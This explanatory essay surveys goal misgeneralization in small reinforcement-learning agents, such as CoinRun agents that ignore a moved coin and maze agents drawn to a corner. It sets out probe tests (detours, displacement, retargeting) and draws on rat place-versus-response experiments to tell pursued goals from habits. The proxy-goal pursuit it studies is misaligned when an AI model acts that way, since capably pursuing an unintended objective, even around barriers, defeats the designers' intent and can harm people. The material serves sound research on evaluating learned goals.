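# Behavioral tests for telling a pursued goal from a movement habit in small trained policies

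## Why training cannot show whether a policy pursues a goal or follows a habit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. When their surroundings change, small neural networks trained this way sometimes keep their skill but go to the wrong place. For example, if a network learned to reach a coin at the end of a game level and someone then moves the coin, the network runs past it and continues to the end. The network may be steering toward the end of the level, in which case it would find another route if the usual one were blocked. Or it may only have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. The training record fits both explanations, so researchers need behavioral tests on the finished network to tell them apart.

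### Rewards, policies and levels

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard formal model. The learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its next actions, written π(a | s) for an action a in a state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, which may be success, death or the time limit. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the policy's expected total reward per episode, usually with a small discount for delay. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which is common in the game studies below, a reward keeps about 95 percent of its value after 50 steps and about 61 percent after 500. Testing begins after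 training, when the policy is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces the reward signal as what defines the agent's goal. This fairly describes the problem the designers set, but not the trained network. The game-playing networks discussed here take in screen pixels and output actions. They do not receive reward as an input; during training, it strengthened the tendencies that happened to lead to it.

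An agent that trains and tests on the same few levels can memorize them. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels, and the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers then chose the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Procedural generation addresses this problem by building each level from a random seed, with its own arrangement of platforms, gaps and enemies. Even so, agents in that study needed as many as 10,000 different levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones.

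Variety of this kind rules out a memorized route, but it doesn't remove regularities that all the levels share. If the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, even 100,000 levels will all have it there. Kirk and colleagues therefore distinguish between tests on fresh levels from the same distribution (the same generator with the same settings) and tests on levels from a different distribution. Fresh levels from the same distribution show whether the skill is general, but only a change of distribution can separate two things that always occurred together in training.

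### The coin and the cheese

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the platform game CoinRun to study how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and the episode ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version of this game and then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agents generally ignored the coin and made their way competently to the right-hand end. DeepMind researchers ran a similar experiment, and selected videos on their web page *Goal Misgeneralization* show an agent that still dodges monsters and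 obstacles until the episode runs out of time, with zero reward.

The second case is a maze in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues generated a new maze for every training level but always put the cheese in the top-right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent went to the empty corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at that corner, but this network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

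Langosco and colleagues call this behavior goal misgeneralization. They define it as a case where an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. The coin and the cheese were the intended goals, which earned reward in training. The end of the level and the corner of the maze are candidates for the proxy goal, a different target that coincided with the intended one during training.

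A capability failure is the other way to do badly: the agent no longer does anything sensible. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted the episodes in which the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end. Their conference slides illustrate this failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. In a three-dimensional example from DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent that normally tours a set of colored spheres gets stuck near the top of the map when the researchers flip its view upside down. This doesn't show what goal the agent had, since an agent stuck in one spot could have been heading anywhere. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure at the intended task as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is capable of that task in the new setting.

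The word "appears" lets one correctly call the CoinRun agent a case of goal misgeneralization without deciding whether it has a destination. Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition, which compares how probable the behavior is for a reward-seeking agent and for an unoptimized rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, though, that they do not formalize what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition requires no goal inside the network. It requires only that the behavior can be viewed as solving some task, and they accept that several tasks may fit the same behavior.

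Papers have described this agent both as seeking a place, the end of the level, and as preferring a direction. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the experiments, gives both descriptions. It says that the agent learns to reach the far right end of the level, and also that it substitutes a simple preference among actions, "move right". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as going to the end of the level, while *Institutional AI* (2026) refers to directional preferences.

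### Equal reward for a place and a direction

A CoinRun policy could have a pursued location, the end of the level. Its actions would depend on where the end is and change in whatever way reaching it requires. Another policy could have a movement rule, a fixed link from direction or local cues to actions that don't serve to reach any particular place. It would move right, and jump when there is an obstacle or a gap ahead.

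In an ordinary training level, the character starts at the left and must go right to reach the end. Both policies run right, jump at the same points and touch the coin at the same step. Both earn the full reward with the same discount, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish them by reward. Shah and colleagues make the general point that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the built-in biases of the network and the learning method, and on chance factors such as the random initial weights.

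More training of the same kind does not help an observer either. Let A stand for the pursued location, B for the movement rule, and D for everything the agent did in training. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict the same behavior on every training level, the factor in the first bracket equals 1 however many episodes D contains, so the observer's odds don't change.

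Moving the coin in test levels does little to show whether a policy is heading for the end of the level or just moving right. It separates the coin from the end, and the agents' indifference to the coin is good evidence that they weren't pursuing it. But the end was still to the right, so either kind of policy would have run past the coin. Changing the training has the same limit. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, because some levels then rewarded reaching the coin rather than the end. A policy trained without such levels gets no comparable correction to separate heading for the end from moving right.

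The argument holds only if the habit is good enough for the training levels, so that should be checked first. If some levels had forced the character to double back to the left, a simple rule of moving right would have lost reward there, and success in training would be evidence against that rule. The maze comes closer to this situation because Langosco and colleagues built their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which in its basic form leaves exactly one route between any two squares. A mouse that could only go up and right would soon reach a dead end. In the comments on the 2021 account, a reader, adamShimi, remarked that getting to the corner seems much more complex than always moving right. A movement rule for the maze would have to use local cues, such as the shape of the passages around the mouse, which makes the habit explanation less simple but does not refute it.

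### Different forecasts for a new layout

The two explanations predict different behavior in some layouts. If the end of the level is to the left of the starting point, a policy that pursues the end turns left, provided that it can recognize the end there, while a policy that moves right goes the wrong way. If a high wall blocks the direct path and the only way through begins with several steps back, a policy that follows the movement rule keeps jumping at the wall. CoinRun also stops each training episode when the agent reaches the coin, so training doesn't show what the policy would do after arriving. A policy that pursues the end might stay there, while one that moves right would keep going if the ground continued.

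Mini and colleagues study goals because understanding a system's goals makes it easier to predict what the system will do in untested situations. Whether a policy pursues a goal also matters for safety. A barrier is enough to keep a policy with a simple habit out of a place, but a policy that pursues the place may find a way around. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than capability failure because an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. This concern applies most to a policy that adjusts its route, since a fixed rule does damage only where its movements happen to lead.

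A policy can behave regularly outside its training distribution and still not do what an experimenter would expect from the training set-up, so guessing is a poor substitute for a test. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 percent of the time, favoring color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. These agents tended to favor shape over color. The training reward had not fixed these choices, but they were orderly. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would favor in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

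### Five criteria for a pursued location

To find out which regularity a policy has, an experimenter needs probe trials, test episodes built so that explanations which agree in training predict different behavior. Five criteria guide their design:

- Equifinality under disturbance means that the policy reaches the same end state from different starting points or after different disturbances, much as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* defines the term for systems in general.
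- A detour is a route that first leads away from the target because the direct route is blocked.
- Persistence after displacement means that the policy heads for the target again after the experimenter has set the agent down somewhere off its path, even if it must now move in the opposite direction.
- Transfer to new layouts means that the policy still reaches the target after a rearrangement such as mirroring the grid or swapping start and target, two of the changes that Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, made while keeping the task equally hard.
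- Retargeting means changing where the policy goes, without retraining, by moving the target or by editing the network's internal record of it, as Mini and colleagues did when they altered one activation and often drew the mouse toward a chosen part of the maze.

These tests can show that the position of some place governs what a policy does, and an edit inside the network can show which part of it carries that influence, but they do not settle what a goal is. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) report that philosophers have reached no consensus on that question. Two marks of goal-directed systems recur in the literature: persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find the way from different starting points. A homing torpedo has both, but so does a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl from wherever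 it is released, and few people would say the ball has a goal. Lee and McShea offer ways to measure the two properties but decline to name a value above which a system counts as goal-directed. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, adds that biologists attribute goals in three different contexts, one of which is the dispute over whether animals are capable of goal-directed behavior.

Failing a test is no clearer evidence about an agent's goals than passing one. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, whatever it is pursuing. A CoinRun agent that does not take a detour may have no destination, or it may be unable to make the jump the detour requires.

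## Writing the rival explanations as rules with different predictions

"It moves right" and "it goes to the end of the level" are too vague to test. The first doesn't specify what the policy does at a wall, and the second doesn't specify where the end is once the level gets longer. An experimenter has to rewrite each phrase as a rule that gives an action for every state the tests can produce, including a square where walls block both useful directions, a choice between two equally short routes, and the target itself.

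A goal does not specify which actions a policy will take. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes goals from policies in this way and points out that policies of differing complexity can serve the same goal. To predict actions from a goal, the experimenter must also assume something about the policy's skill, usually that it takes a shortest unblocked route to the target. If the prediction fails, either the proposed goal or the assumption about skill may be wrong.

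The network's inputs and memory also limit the candidate rules. A policy cannot count out eight steps without a memory or a clock, and it cannot pursue coordinates unless it can infer its position from its observations. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks for their game agents, which therefore kept no record of earlier steps. Such an agent could follow a memorized route only by choosing each move from what is currently on the screen.

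### Eight candidate rules

For a small navigation policy, these eight candidates are worth writing down:

- A memorized action sequence is a fixed list, such as eight steps right and then eight up, which the policy carries out whatever happens. In a variant without a clock, the list links each square on the route to an action. The experimenter must then say what happens on other squares. Langosco and colleagues assumed random behavior there when they modeled a memorized route in a gridworld.
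- A body turn at a junction depends on which way the agent is facing. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts how the psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues considered this explanation for rats in mazes: training might have taught the rats to turn right at the choice point, or to head for the place where the food was.
- A compass direction with obstacle handling uses the fixed axes of the map, so the agent's heading makes no difference. "Right if free, otherwise up" is a rule of this kind.
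- Approach to a visible cue means taking any open step that brings the agent closer to something it can see, and standing still if there is no such step. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues considered a tall, left-facing wall as a possible cue, because the training levels ended at one.
- Pursuit of fixed coordinates means taking a shortest open route to one numbered square, whatever the size of the map.
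- Pursuit of a relational place means taking a shortest open route to a place such as "the top-right corner", which moves when the map grows.
- Pursuit of a visible object means taking a shortest open route to an object with stated features, such as its shape or color. Earlier targets belong on the list too: when Brown and Young retrained maze agents on a second object, the agents kept some preference for features of the first.
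- A mixture switches between rules by context. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to forecast the behavior of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. One commenter guessed that it would go to the top right in general but turn to the cheese when near it, perhaps within five squares.

Occasionally the rule can be read directly from the policy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes policies in the form of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the observation. One such policy solved a small grid in which the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. Its tree told the agent to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and not to step into lava. Nothing in the tree led the agent around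 lava or toward a goal elsewhere, so it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks failed in the same way on this task, but they have no readable tree, so the experimenter must supply the candidate rules.

### A worked example on a 9 by 9 grid

Take an open grid of 9 by 9 squares, numbered by column from the left and row from the bottom. The agent starts at (1,1), the reward is at (9,9), and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Three candidates are enough to show the method:

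- The direction rule is "right if free, otherwise up", and the agent stays put if it can do neither.
- The coordinate-seeker takes a shortest open route to (9,9).
- The corner-seeker takes a shortest open route to the top-right corner.

The two location-seekers need a tie-breaking rule because there are 12,870 shortest routes from (1,1) to (9,9). Suppose they move sideways whenever a shortest route allows it. All three candidates then move along the bottom row to (9,1) and up the right-hand side, reaching (9,9) after 16 moves.

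They also give the same action in every other square of this grid, so changing the starting square can't distinguish them. A memorized sequence of eight steps right and eight up doesn't match their moves from every square, but it also always ends at (9,9), because eight steps are enough to reach either edge and the walls block any extra steps. An experimenter could try all 80 new starting squares, see the agent reach the same corner every time, and still not know whether it was pursuing the corner.

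If the grid is enlarged to 13 by 13 and the agent starts at (12,12), the direction rule and the corner-seeker both move one step right and one step up, to (13,13). The coordinate-seeker moves three squares left and three down, to (9,9). Starting at (1,1) in the enlarged grid would not distinguish the coordinate-seeker from the memorized sequence, because both would still end at (9,9). From (12,12), the sequence runs into the walls and ends at (13,13).

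Studies of animals have long used changes of this kind. *Middle identification for rhesus monkeys is influenced by number but not extent* describes the "expansion test". An animal first learns to find a hidden goal from the goal's position among landmarks. The researchers then move the landmarks to see which spatial relationships the animal was using.

Enlarging the grid separates the coordinate-seeker from the other two, but the direction rule and the corner-seeker make the same predictions in an open grid of any size. Adding walls can separate them. In the 9 by 9 grid, walls at (6,1) and (5,2) block both right and up for an agent starting at (5,1), so the direction rule leaves it stuck. Both location-seekers step left to (4,1), climb to (4,3) and go around the walls, reaching (9,9) in 14 moves instead of the 12 they would need without walls.

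Adding "otherwise left" to the direction rule does not get the agent out of the pocket. It steps left to (4,1), finds the square to its right free, steps back into the pocket, and repeats this forever. A step away from the target is therefore weak evidence of a pursued goal unless the agent then reaches the target. More elaborate feedback rules, such as following a wall, can get an agent out of pockets like this one.

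A single layout of the 13 by 13 grid can also separate all three candidates, with walls at (11,10) and (10,11) and the agent starting at (10,10). The direction rule leaves the agent stuck, the coordinate-seeker reaches (9,9) in two moves, and the corner-seeker goes around the walls and reaches (13,13) in eight.

### States where the candidates disagree

A test can distinguish the candidates only in states where they predict different actions, and such states can be rare. In the open 13 by 13 grid, the direction rule and the coordinate-seeker agree on 104 of the 169 squares, those in the eight left-hand columns. In the 9 by 9 grid with the pocket, the direction rule and the corner-seeker disagree on only two of the 79 open squares, (4,1) and (5,1), and they produce identical runs from 74 of the 79 starting squares. An experimenter who chose starting squares at random would collect mostly runs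 that favor neither candidate, and a high average success rate would hide the few runs that favor one.

TurnTrout applies the same idea to the cheese maze by defining a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The post's detailed forecasts leave out mazes without a decision square and mazes where the cheese is in the region it occupied during training.

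*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole levels in this way. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. One such policy is enough because one shortest route to the corner may pass over the cheese while another misses it. These definitions compare two reward functions, but a movement rule may not have one, so the experimenter has to compare its actions directly with those of the location-seeker.

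Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy pursuing the proxy goal can come close to the best possible training reward if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough in training. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a candidate rule should stay on the list even if it would have lost a little reward on a few training levels.

Candidate rules can predict different actions even in a familiar environment if something pushes the agent off its usual path. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicated which of two goals would be rewarded. The agents could remember the signal, but once they always took one path after green and another after purple, they could choose the correct goal from their position alone. "Go to the goal that matches the signal" and "go to the goal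 that matches this path" then predicted the same action at every step. When the researchers added ice that made agents slide from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such habits as shortcuts that work only on the trajectories the agent typically follows, and treats their failure as a special case of failure outside the training distribution.

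### Experimental unidentifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, faces the same problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two parts. Representational unidentifiability covers differences between reward functions that no behavior could reveal. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what the agent does, and a constant reward makes every behavior optimal. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behavior in another environment, so observing the agent in a well-chosen new environment can remove it.

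Amin and Singh give the example of a walled grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value x alone, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Amin and Singh rearrange the walls, and the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In another arrangement, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows how the two rewards compare.

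Langosco and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization. The 9 by 9 grid without obstacles is a small example of experimental unidentifiability, and testing on the larger grid and with the pocket reduces it.

Carefully chosen experiments can reduce error much more than random ones. Amin and Singh tested a greedy method on simulated agents in 10 by 10 mazes. In each round, the method searched for the maze that would rule out the most reward functions even if it gave its least informative result. The largest true reward was 10, and after 25 mazes the greedy method's error was about 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two random methods. With any single maze, the lowest error was above 5. With only eight candidates, an experimenter can do the same by hand, choosing each layout so that every likely outcome eliminates at least one candidate. *Repeated Inverse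 Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also relies on several tasks, and notes that if a human and an agent share only one environment, the ambiguity remains even when the human can interact with the agent.

These methods need some adaptation before they can distinguish a habit from a goal. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally for some reward, and they exclude constant rewards from what an algorithm must identify. Any behavior, including a habit, is optimal under a constant reward, so that reward cannot predict what the habit will do. The comparison therefore has to include the habit as a separate rule.

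### Predictions to fix before the tests

Once the candidate rules are written out, the experimenter can work out what each predicts and record the predictions before running any tests. TurnTrout describes a team whose members individually recorded their forecasts during the project to guard against hindsight. They asked separately whether straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and whether the number of steps through the maze would, a distinction that a less precise forecast would have missed.

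The table below applies all eight candidates to one version of the 9 by 9 grid. The reward is a visible object at (9,9), and reaching it ends the episode. A painted panel on the wall marks the top-right corner and serves as the cue. The agent starts at (1,1) facing right. The body-turn rule is "go straight, and turn left whenever the way ahead is closed". The mixture follows the direction rule until the object is within three steps, then takes a shortest route to it.

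The five tests, one for each criterion, are:

- For equifinality, the experimenter replaces the agent's first two moves with steps up, without changing its heading.
- For the detour, the agent starts at (5,1) in the pocket.
- For displacement, the agent starts at (12,12) in the 13 by 13 grid, still facing right. The object stays at (9,9), and the panel moves with the corner.
- For the new layout, the experimenter mirrors the grid, so that the agent starts at (9,1) facing left and the object and panel are at the top left.
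- For retargeting, only the object moves, to (3,7) in one run and to (6,3) in another.

| Candidate | Equifinality | Detour | Displacement | New layout | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized sequence | Ends at (7,9) | Stuck | (13,13) | (9,9) | (9,9) both times |
| Body turn | (9,9) | Runs back and forth on the bottom row | Circles the outer wall | (1,9), after 32 moves | Circles the outer wall both times |
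| Compass direction | (9,9) | Stuck | (13,13) | (9,9) | (9,9) both times |
| Approach to the panel | (9,9) | Stuck | (13,13) | (1,9) | (9,9) both times |
| Fixed coordinates | (9,9) | (9,9) in 14 moves | Turns back to (9,9) | (9,9) | (9,9) both times |
| Top-right corner | (9,9) | (9,9) in 14 moves | (13,13) | (9,9) | (9,9) both times |
| Visible object | (9,9) | (9,9) in 14 moves | Turns back to (9,9) | (1,9) | Reaches the object both times |
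| Mixture | (9,9) | Stuck | (13,13) | (9,9) | Ignores it at (3,7), reaches it at (6,3) |

Every two rows differ in at least one column, but no single column separates them all. The equifinality test eliminates only the memorized sequence. The detour test separates the three candidates that plan a route from the rest, and the displacement test then separates the corner-seeker from the coordinate-seeker. In the retargeting test, both of these behave like the direction rule because the experimenter has moved something they do not pursue. Enlarging the grid moves the corner, but nothing visible marks the coordinates, so only a change inside the network could redirect the coordinate-seeker.

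Some rows may need splitting. "The corner" could mean the top-right corner or the corner farthest from the start, which are the same place in training. In the mirrored grid the farthest corner is (1,9), so an agent that went there might be pursuing the corner, the object or the panel. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* describes a similar ambiguity in an experiment on rats. Hamilton and colleagues shifted a pool within a room, and adult rats tended to swim to the platform's old position relative to the pool. Hamilton and colleagues took this as evidence that the rats followed a compass bearing, but the review suggests that the rats may instead have been swimming to a place defined by the pool's edge.

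The predictions in the detour column depend on the policy having learned to step left, so the experimenter should first check that it has, using a layout where the candidate rules make the same prediction.

A trained policy gives probabilities for its actions, so one stray step should not refute a rule. Each rule needs an allowance for error, set in advance, which makes it possible to compare how probable the observed runs are under each rule. Experimenters also need to set the time limit, define arrival, and decide how to treat runs that match no prediction beforehand. Brown and Young recorded runs in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps as a separate outcome, so these runs did not count as a preference for either object.

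## How animal experiments separate places from movements

Several of the tests for trained policies come from research on rats. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists disagreed about whether a rat trained to run a maze for food learned where the food was or learned a set of movements. To find out, they built mazes in which a rat heading for a place and a rat repeating a movement would end up in different arms.

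### The dispute between Tolman and Hull

Clark Hull, whose *Principles of Behavior* appeared in 1943, explained maze running by habits that link a stimulus to a response. In his theory, the link grows stronger each time the response reduces a drive such as hunger, and after many repetitions the stimulus can set off the response even in an animal that is barely hungry. As Goodman recounts, Hull kept purpose and expectation out of the theory. Hull advised thinking of an animal as a robot built from unfamiliar materials, to avoid crediting it with human thoughts.

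Edward Tolman thought that rats learn how the parts of a maze relate to one another and use this knowledge, which he later called a cognitive map, to reach the food. Rats in his laboratory had taken shortcuts they had never practiced, which a chain of learned movements could not easily explain.

Ordinary maze training could not distinguish the two theories, because both predict that a rat will get faster and make fewer errors. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish set out to compare learning a turn with learning a place. They had also considered that rats might follow paths with certain markings, such as a pattern of knotholes, but set this aside because earlier work suggested that rats had trouble using cues inside a maze to find their way.

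### Three tasks in a plus-shaped maze

Tolman and colleagues used a cross-shaped maze. The rat starts at the end of the north or south arm, runs to the center, and chooses between the east and west arms.

In the place learning task, the food is always in the same arm, for example the west one. A rat that starts in the north arm faces south and must turn right to reach the food, while a rat that starts in the south arm must turn left, so no single turn works from both starts.

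The response learning task reverses this by rewarding a movement instead of a place. The food is in the west arm when the rat starts in the north and in the east arm when it starts in the south, so a right turn always leads to food.

Rats learned the place task much faster. Tolman and colleagues concluded that a disposition to head for the goal is simpler and more primitive than a disposition to turn right. They assumed, as others did at the time, that whatever an animal learns faster comes more naturally to it. But how easily rats learn each rule when the other isn't rewarded doesn't show which rule they follow after training that rewarded both, which is the usual situation with a trained policy.

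Tolman's former student Hugh Blodgett and McCutchan addressed that problem with what researchers now call the dual-solution task. Every training run starts in the same arm, say the north, and the food is always in the west arm. A rat can succeed by turning right or by going to the food's location. Its behavior looks the same either way, so only a probe trial can show which it is doing.

In the original version, the surroundings were uniform except for a reflective disc, ten inches across, just outside the maze. To test the rats, Blodgett and McCutchan moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that steered by the disc would enter the opposite arm, whereas a rat with a turning habit would turn as before. Most of the rats turned as before, so Blodgett and McCutchan concluded, contrary to Tolman, that the response disposition was stronger.

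Goodman points out that a rat in this design may simply have a habit of running toward the single disc, so a rat that passed the test as a "place learner" might not have learned a place. Later researchers therefore surrounded the maze with several objects, left them where they were, and moved the rat instead, starting it in the arm opposite the one it had trained from. For example, a rat trained from the north arm turns right to reach food in the west arm. When it starts from the south arm, it ends up in the east arm if it repeats the right turn, and it has to turn left to return to the old food location.

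### Why laboratories got different answers

Some of the other laboratories that used these tasks found that place learning dominated, while others found that response learning did. In a 1957 review, the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use all the relevant cues, rather than being place learners or response learners by nature. The weight a rat gives each kind of cue depends on how much of it the maze provides and on what the rat can sense.

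Visual surroundings strongly affected both learning and probe choices. With many distinct objects around the maze, rats learned the place task faster than the response task and tended to choose the old food location in the dual-solution probe. In bare surroundings, they tended to repeat the learned turn. Extra objects also slowed learning in the response task. Goodman suggests that the objects helped rats return to where they had last found food, which is a mistake in that task because the food's location changes.

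More training usually shifted rats from heading to a place to repeating a turn, at least when working for food. This fits Hull's idea that a habit needs many repetitions. In one study, giving rats a memory problem during the same training blocked the shift. Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024), in *Rodent maze studies*, add that using few starting locations can also push animals from map-based navigation toward remembered turns. Rats learned places quickly when trials were 30 seconds apart and slowly when they were 15 to 30 minutes apart, and the opposite was true for turns.

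Stress also favors turning. Rats relied more on turns after experimenters restrained them, exposed them to the smell of a predator or played a tone previously paired with a shock. Drugs that cause anxiety improve response learning, but similar doses impair place learning. The added turning may therefore come partly from impaired place learning rather than from a stronger habit.

Tolman had anticipated much of this in a 1948 article on cognitive maps. He listed conditions that produce a narrow "strip-map": brain damage, too few cues, too many repetitions of the original path, and excessive motivation or frustration. Such a map would get a rat from one point to another but would not help it if it started somewhere new.

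### Silencing one brain region at a time

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*, tested whether learning a place and learning a movement depend on different parts of the brain. They studied the hippocampus, which contains cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, a region researchers associate with habits.

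The rats ran four trials a day from the same start box to an arm that always contained food. They had one probe trial from the opposite start box on day 8, after 28 training trials, and another on day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each probe, Packard and McGaugh injected salt water or lidocaine into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain. Lidocaine is an anesthetic that temporarily blocks activity in the tissue around it.

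| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

Between day 8 and day 16, untreated rats shifted from choosing the place to repeating the turn. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place but did not produce a preference for the turn, presumably because the turning habit was still weak. On day 16, silencing the caudate nucleus made the rats choose the place again. They still remembered where the food was, although their ordinary behavior that day did not show it. A probe trial therefore shows which kind of learning controls behavior at that moment, but may not reveal everything the animal has learned.

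Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes a later experiment that changed the timing of the shift by giving rats glutamate, a chemical brain cells use to signal one another, after early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus chose the place at both probes, while rats that received it in the caudate nucleus repeated the turn at both. All the rats had the same training runs, so experience alone did not determine which rule came to control their behavior.

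The size of the effect is easier to judge from *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze* (Asem and Holland, 2013), which repeated the behavioral part of the experiment without injections. In the food-rewarded maze, 12 of 16 rats chose the place at their first probe, and 13 of 16 repeated the turn at their last. The group clearly shifted from place to turn, but a few rats differed from the majority on each probe.

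Rats do not always learn the place before the movement habit. When Asem and Holland filled the same apparatus with water and had rats swim to a hidden platform, the order reversed. At the first probe, after two training sessions, 8 of 10 rats in one group and 8 of 12 in another repeated the turn. By the last probe, 21 of 24 chose the place. Asem and Holland suggest that the stress of the water may trigger automatic movements, and that escaping the water then quickly reinforces them.

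### A model of the shift

Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, reproduced the shift with two reinforcement-learning systems that run side by side. The first system, which stands for the hippocampus, learns which locations tend to follow from which others. For each location s, it estimates how often the agent will later occupy each location s′, with distant visits counting for less:

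M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ].

Here γ is the discount factor, and the term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is at s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. This table of expected visits is the successor representation. The system stores the reward R(s′) at each location separately and combines the two to get the value of being at s:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all locations s′.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent always reaches the food, worth 1, in three steps, which ends the run. The entry of M for the food location is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the starting location has the same value. If the food becomes worthless, the system only has to set one entry of R to zero, and the value of the starting location also falls to zero.

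The system that models the dorsal striatum learns directly, without such a table, how much reward tends to follow a movement when a landmark is at a certain distance and angle from the agent. If the food loses its value, the stored estimates stay the same until the agent makes the run again and receives the lower reward.

An arbiter averages the values from the two systems, giving more weight to the one whose recent predictions have been more accurate. The simulated agent explores the maze before training with food, so the location system predicts well from the start and the agent initially chooses the place. The striatal system's reward predictions become more accurate with practice, and the agent then switches to the turn. When Geerts and colleagues partly disabled one system or the other, the agent chose much as the rats did under lidocaine.

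The switch also depends on a bias toward the system that needs less computation, which Geerts and colleagues built into the arbiter. The match with the rats shows that two learners and an arbiter are enough to produce the switch, but other mechanisms might produce it too.

The model also accounts for a case in which rats that pursue a place do worse than rats that don't. In an earlier water-maze experiment, researchers moved a hidden platform and a nearby landmark together before every block of four trials. On the first trial after a move, rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster than intact rats. The intact rats lingered where the platform had been, and the simulated agents did the same. The time taken to reach the platform could, on its own, have suggested that the damaged rats were better at finding places.

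### A direction as the third explanation

The plus-maze probe can distinguish a turn from a place, but not a place from a compass direction. If the food was in the west arm, a rat that heads west and a rat that heads for the food's old location both enter that arm from the south start. The place learning task can't distinguish them either, since going west leads to the food from either start.

Moving the whole maze can separate the two. Suppose each rat starts in the north arm during training and finds food in the west arm, as before. After training, the experimenter slides the maze west until the end of its east arm is where the food used to be. The table shows which arm each kind of rat would choose in the two probes.

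| What the rat has learned | Start in the south arm | Move the maze west and start in the north arm |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | East | West |
| Head west | West | West |
| Go to the food's old location in the room | West | East |

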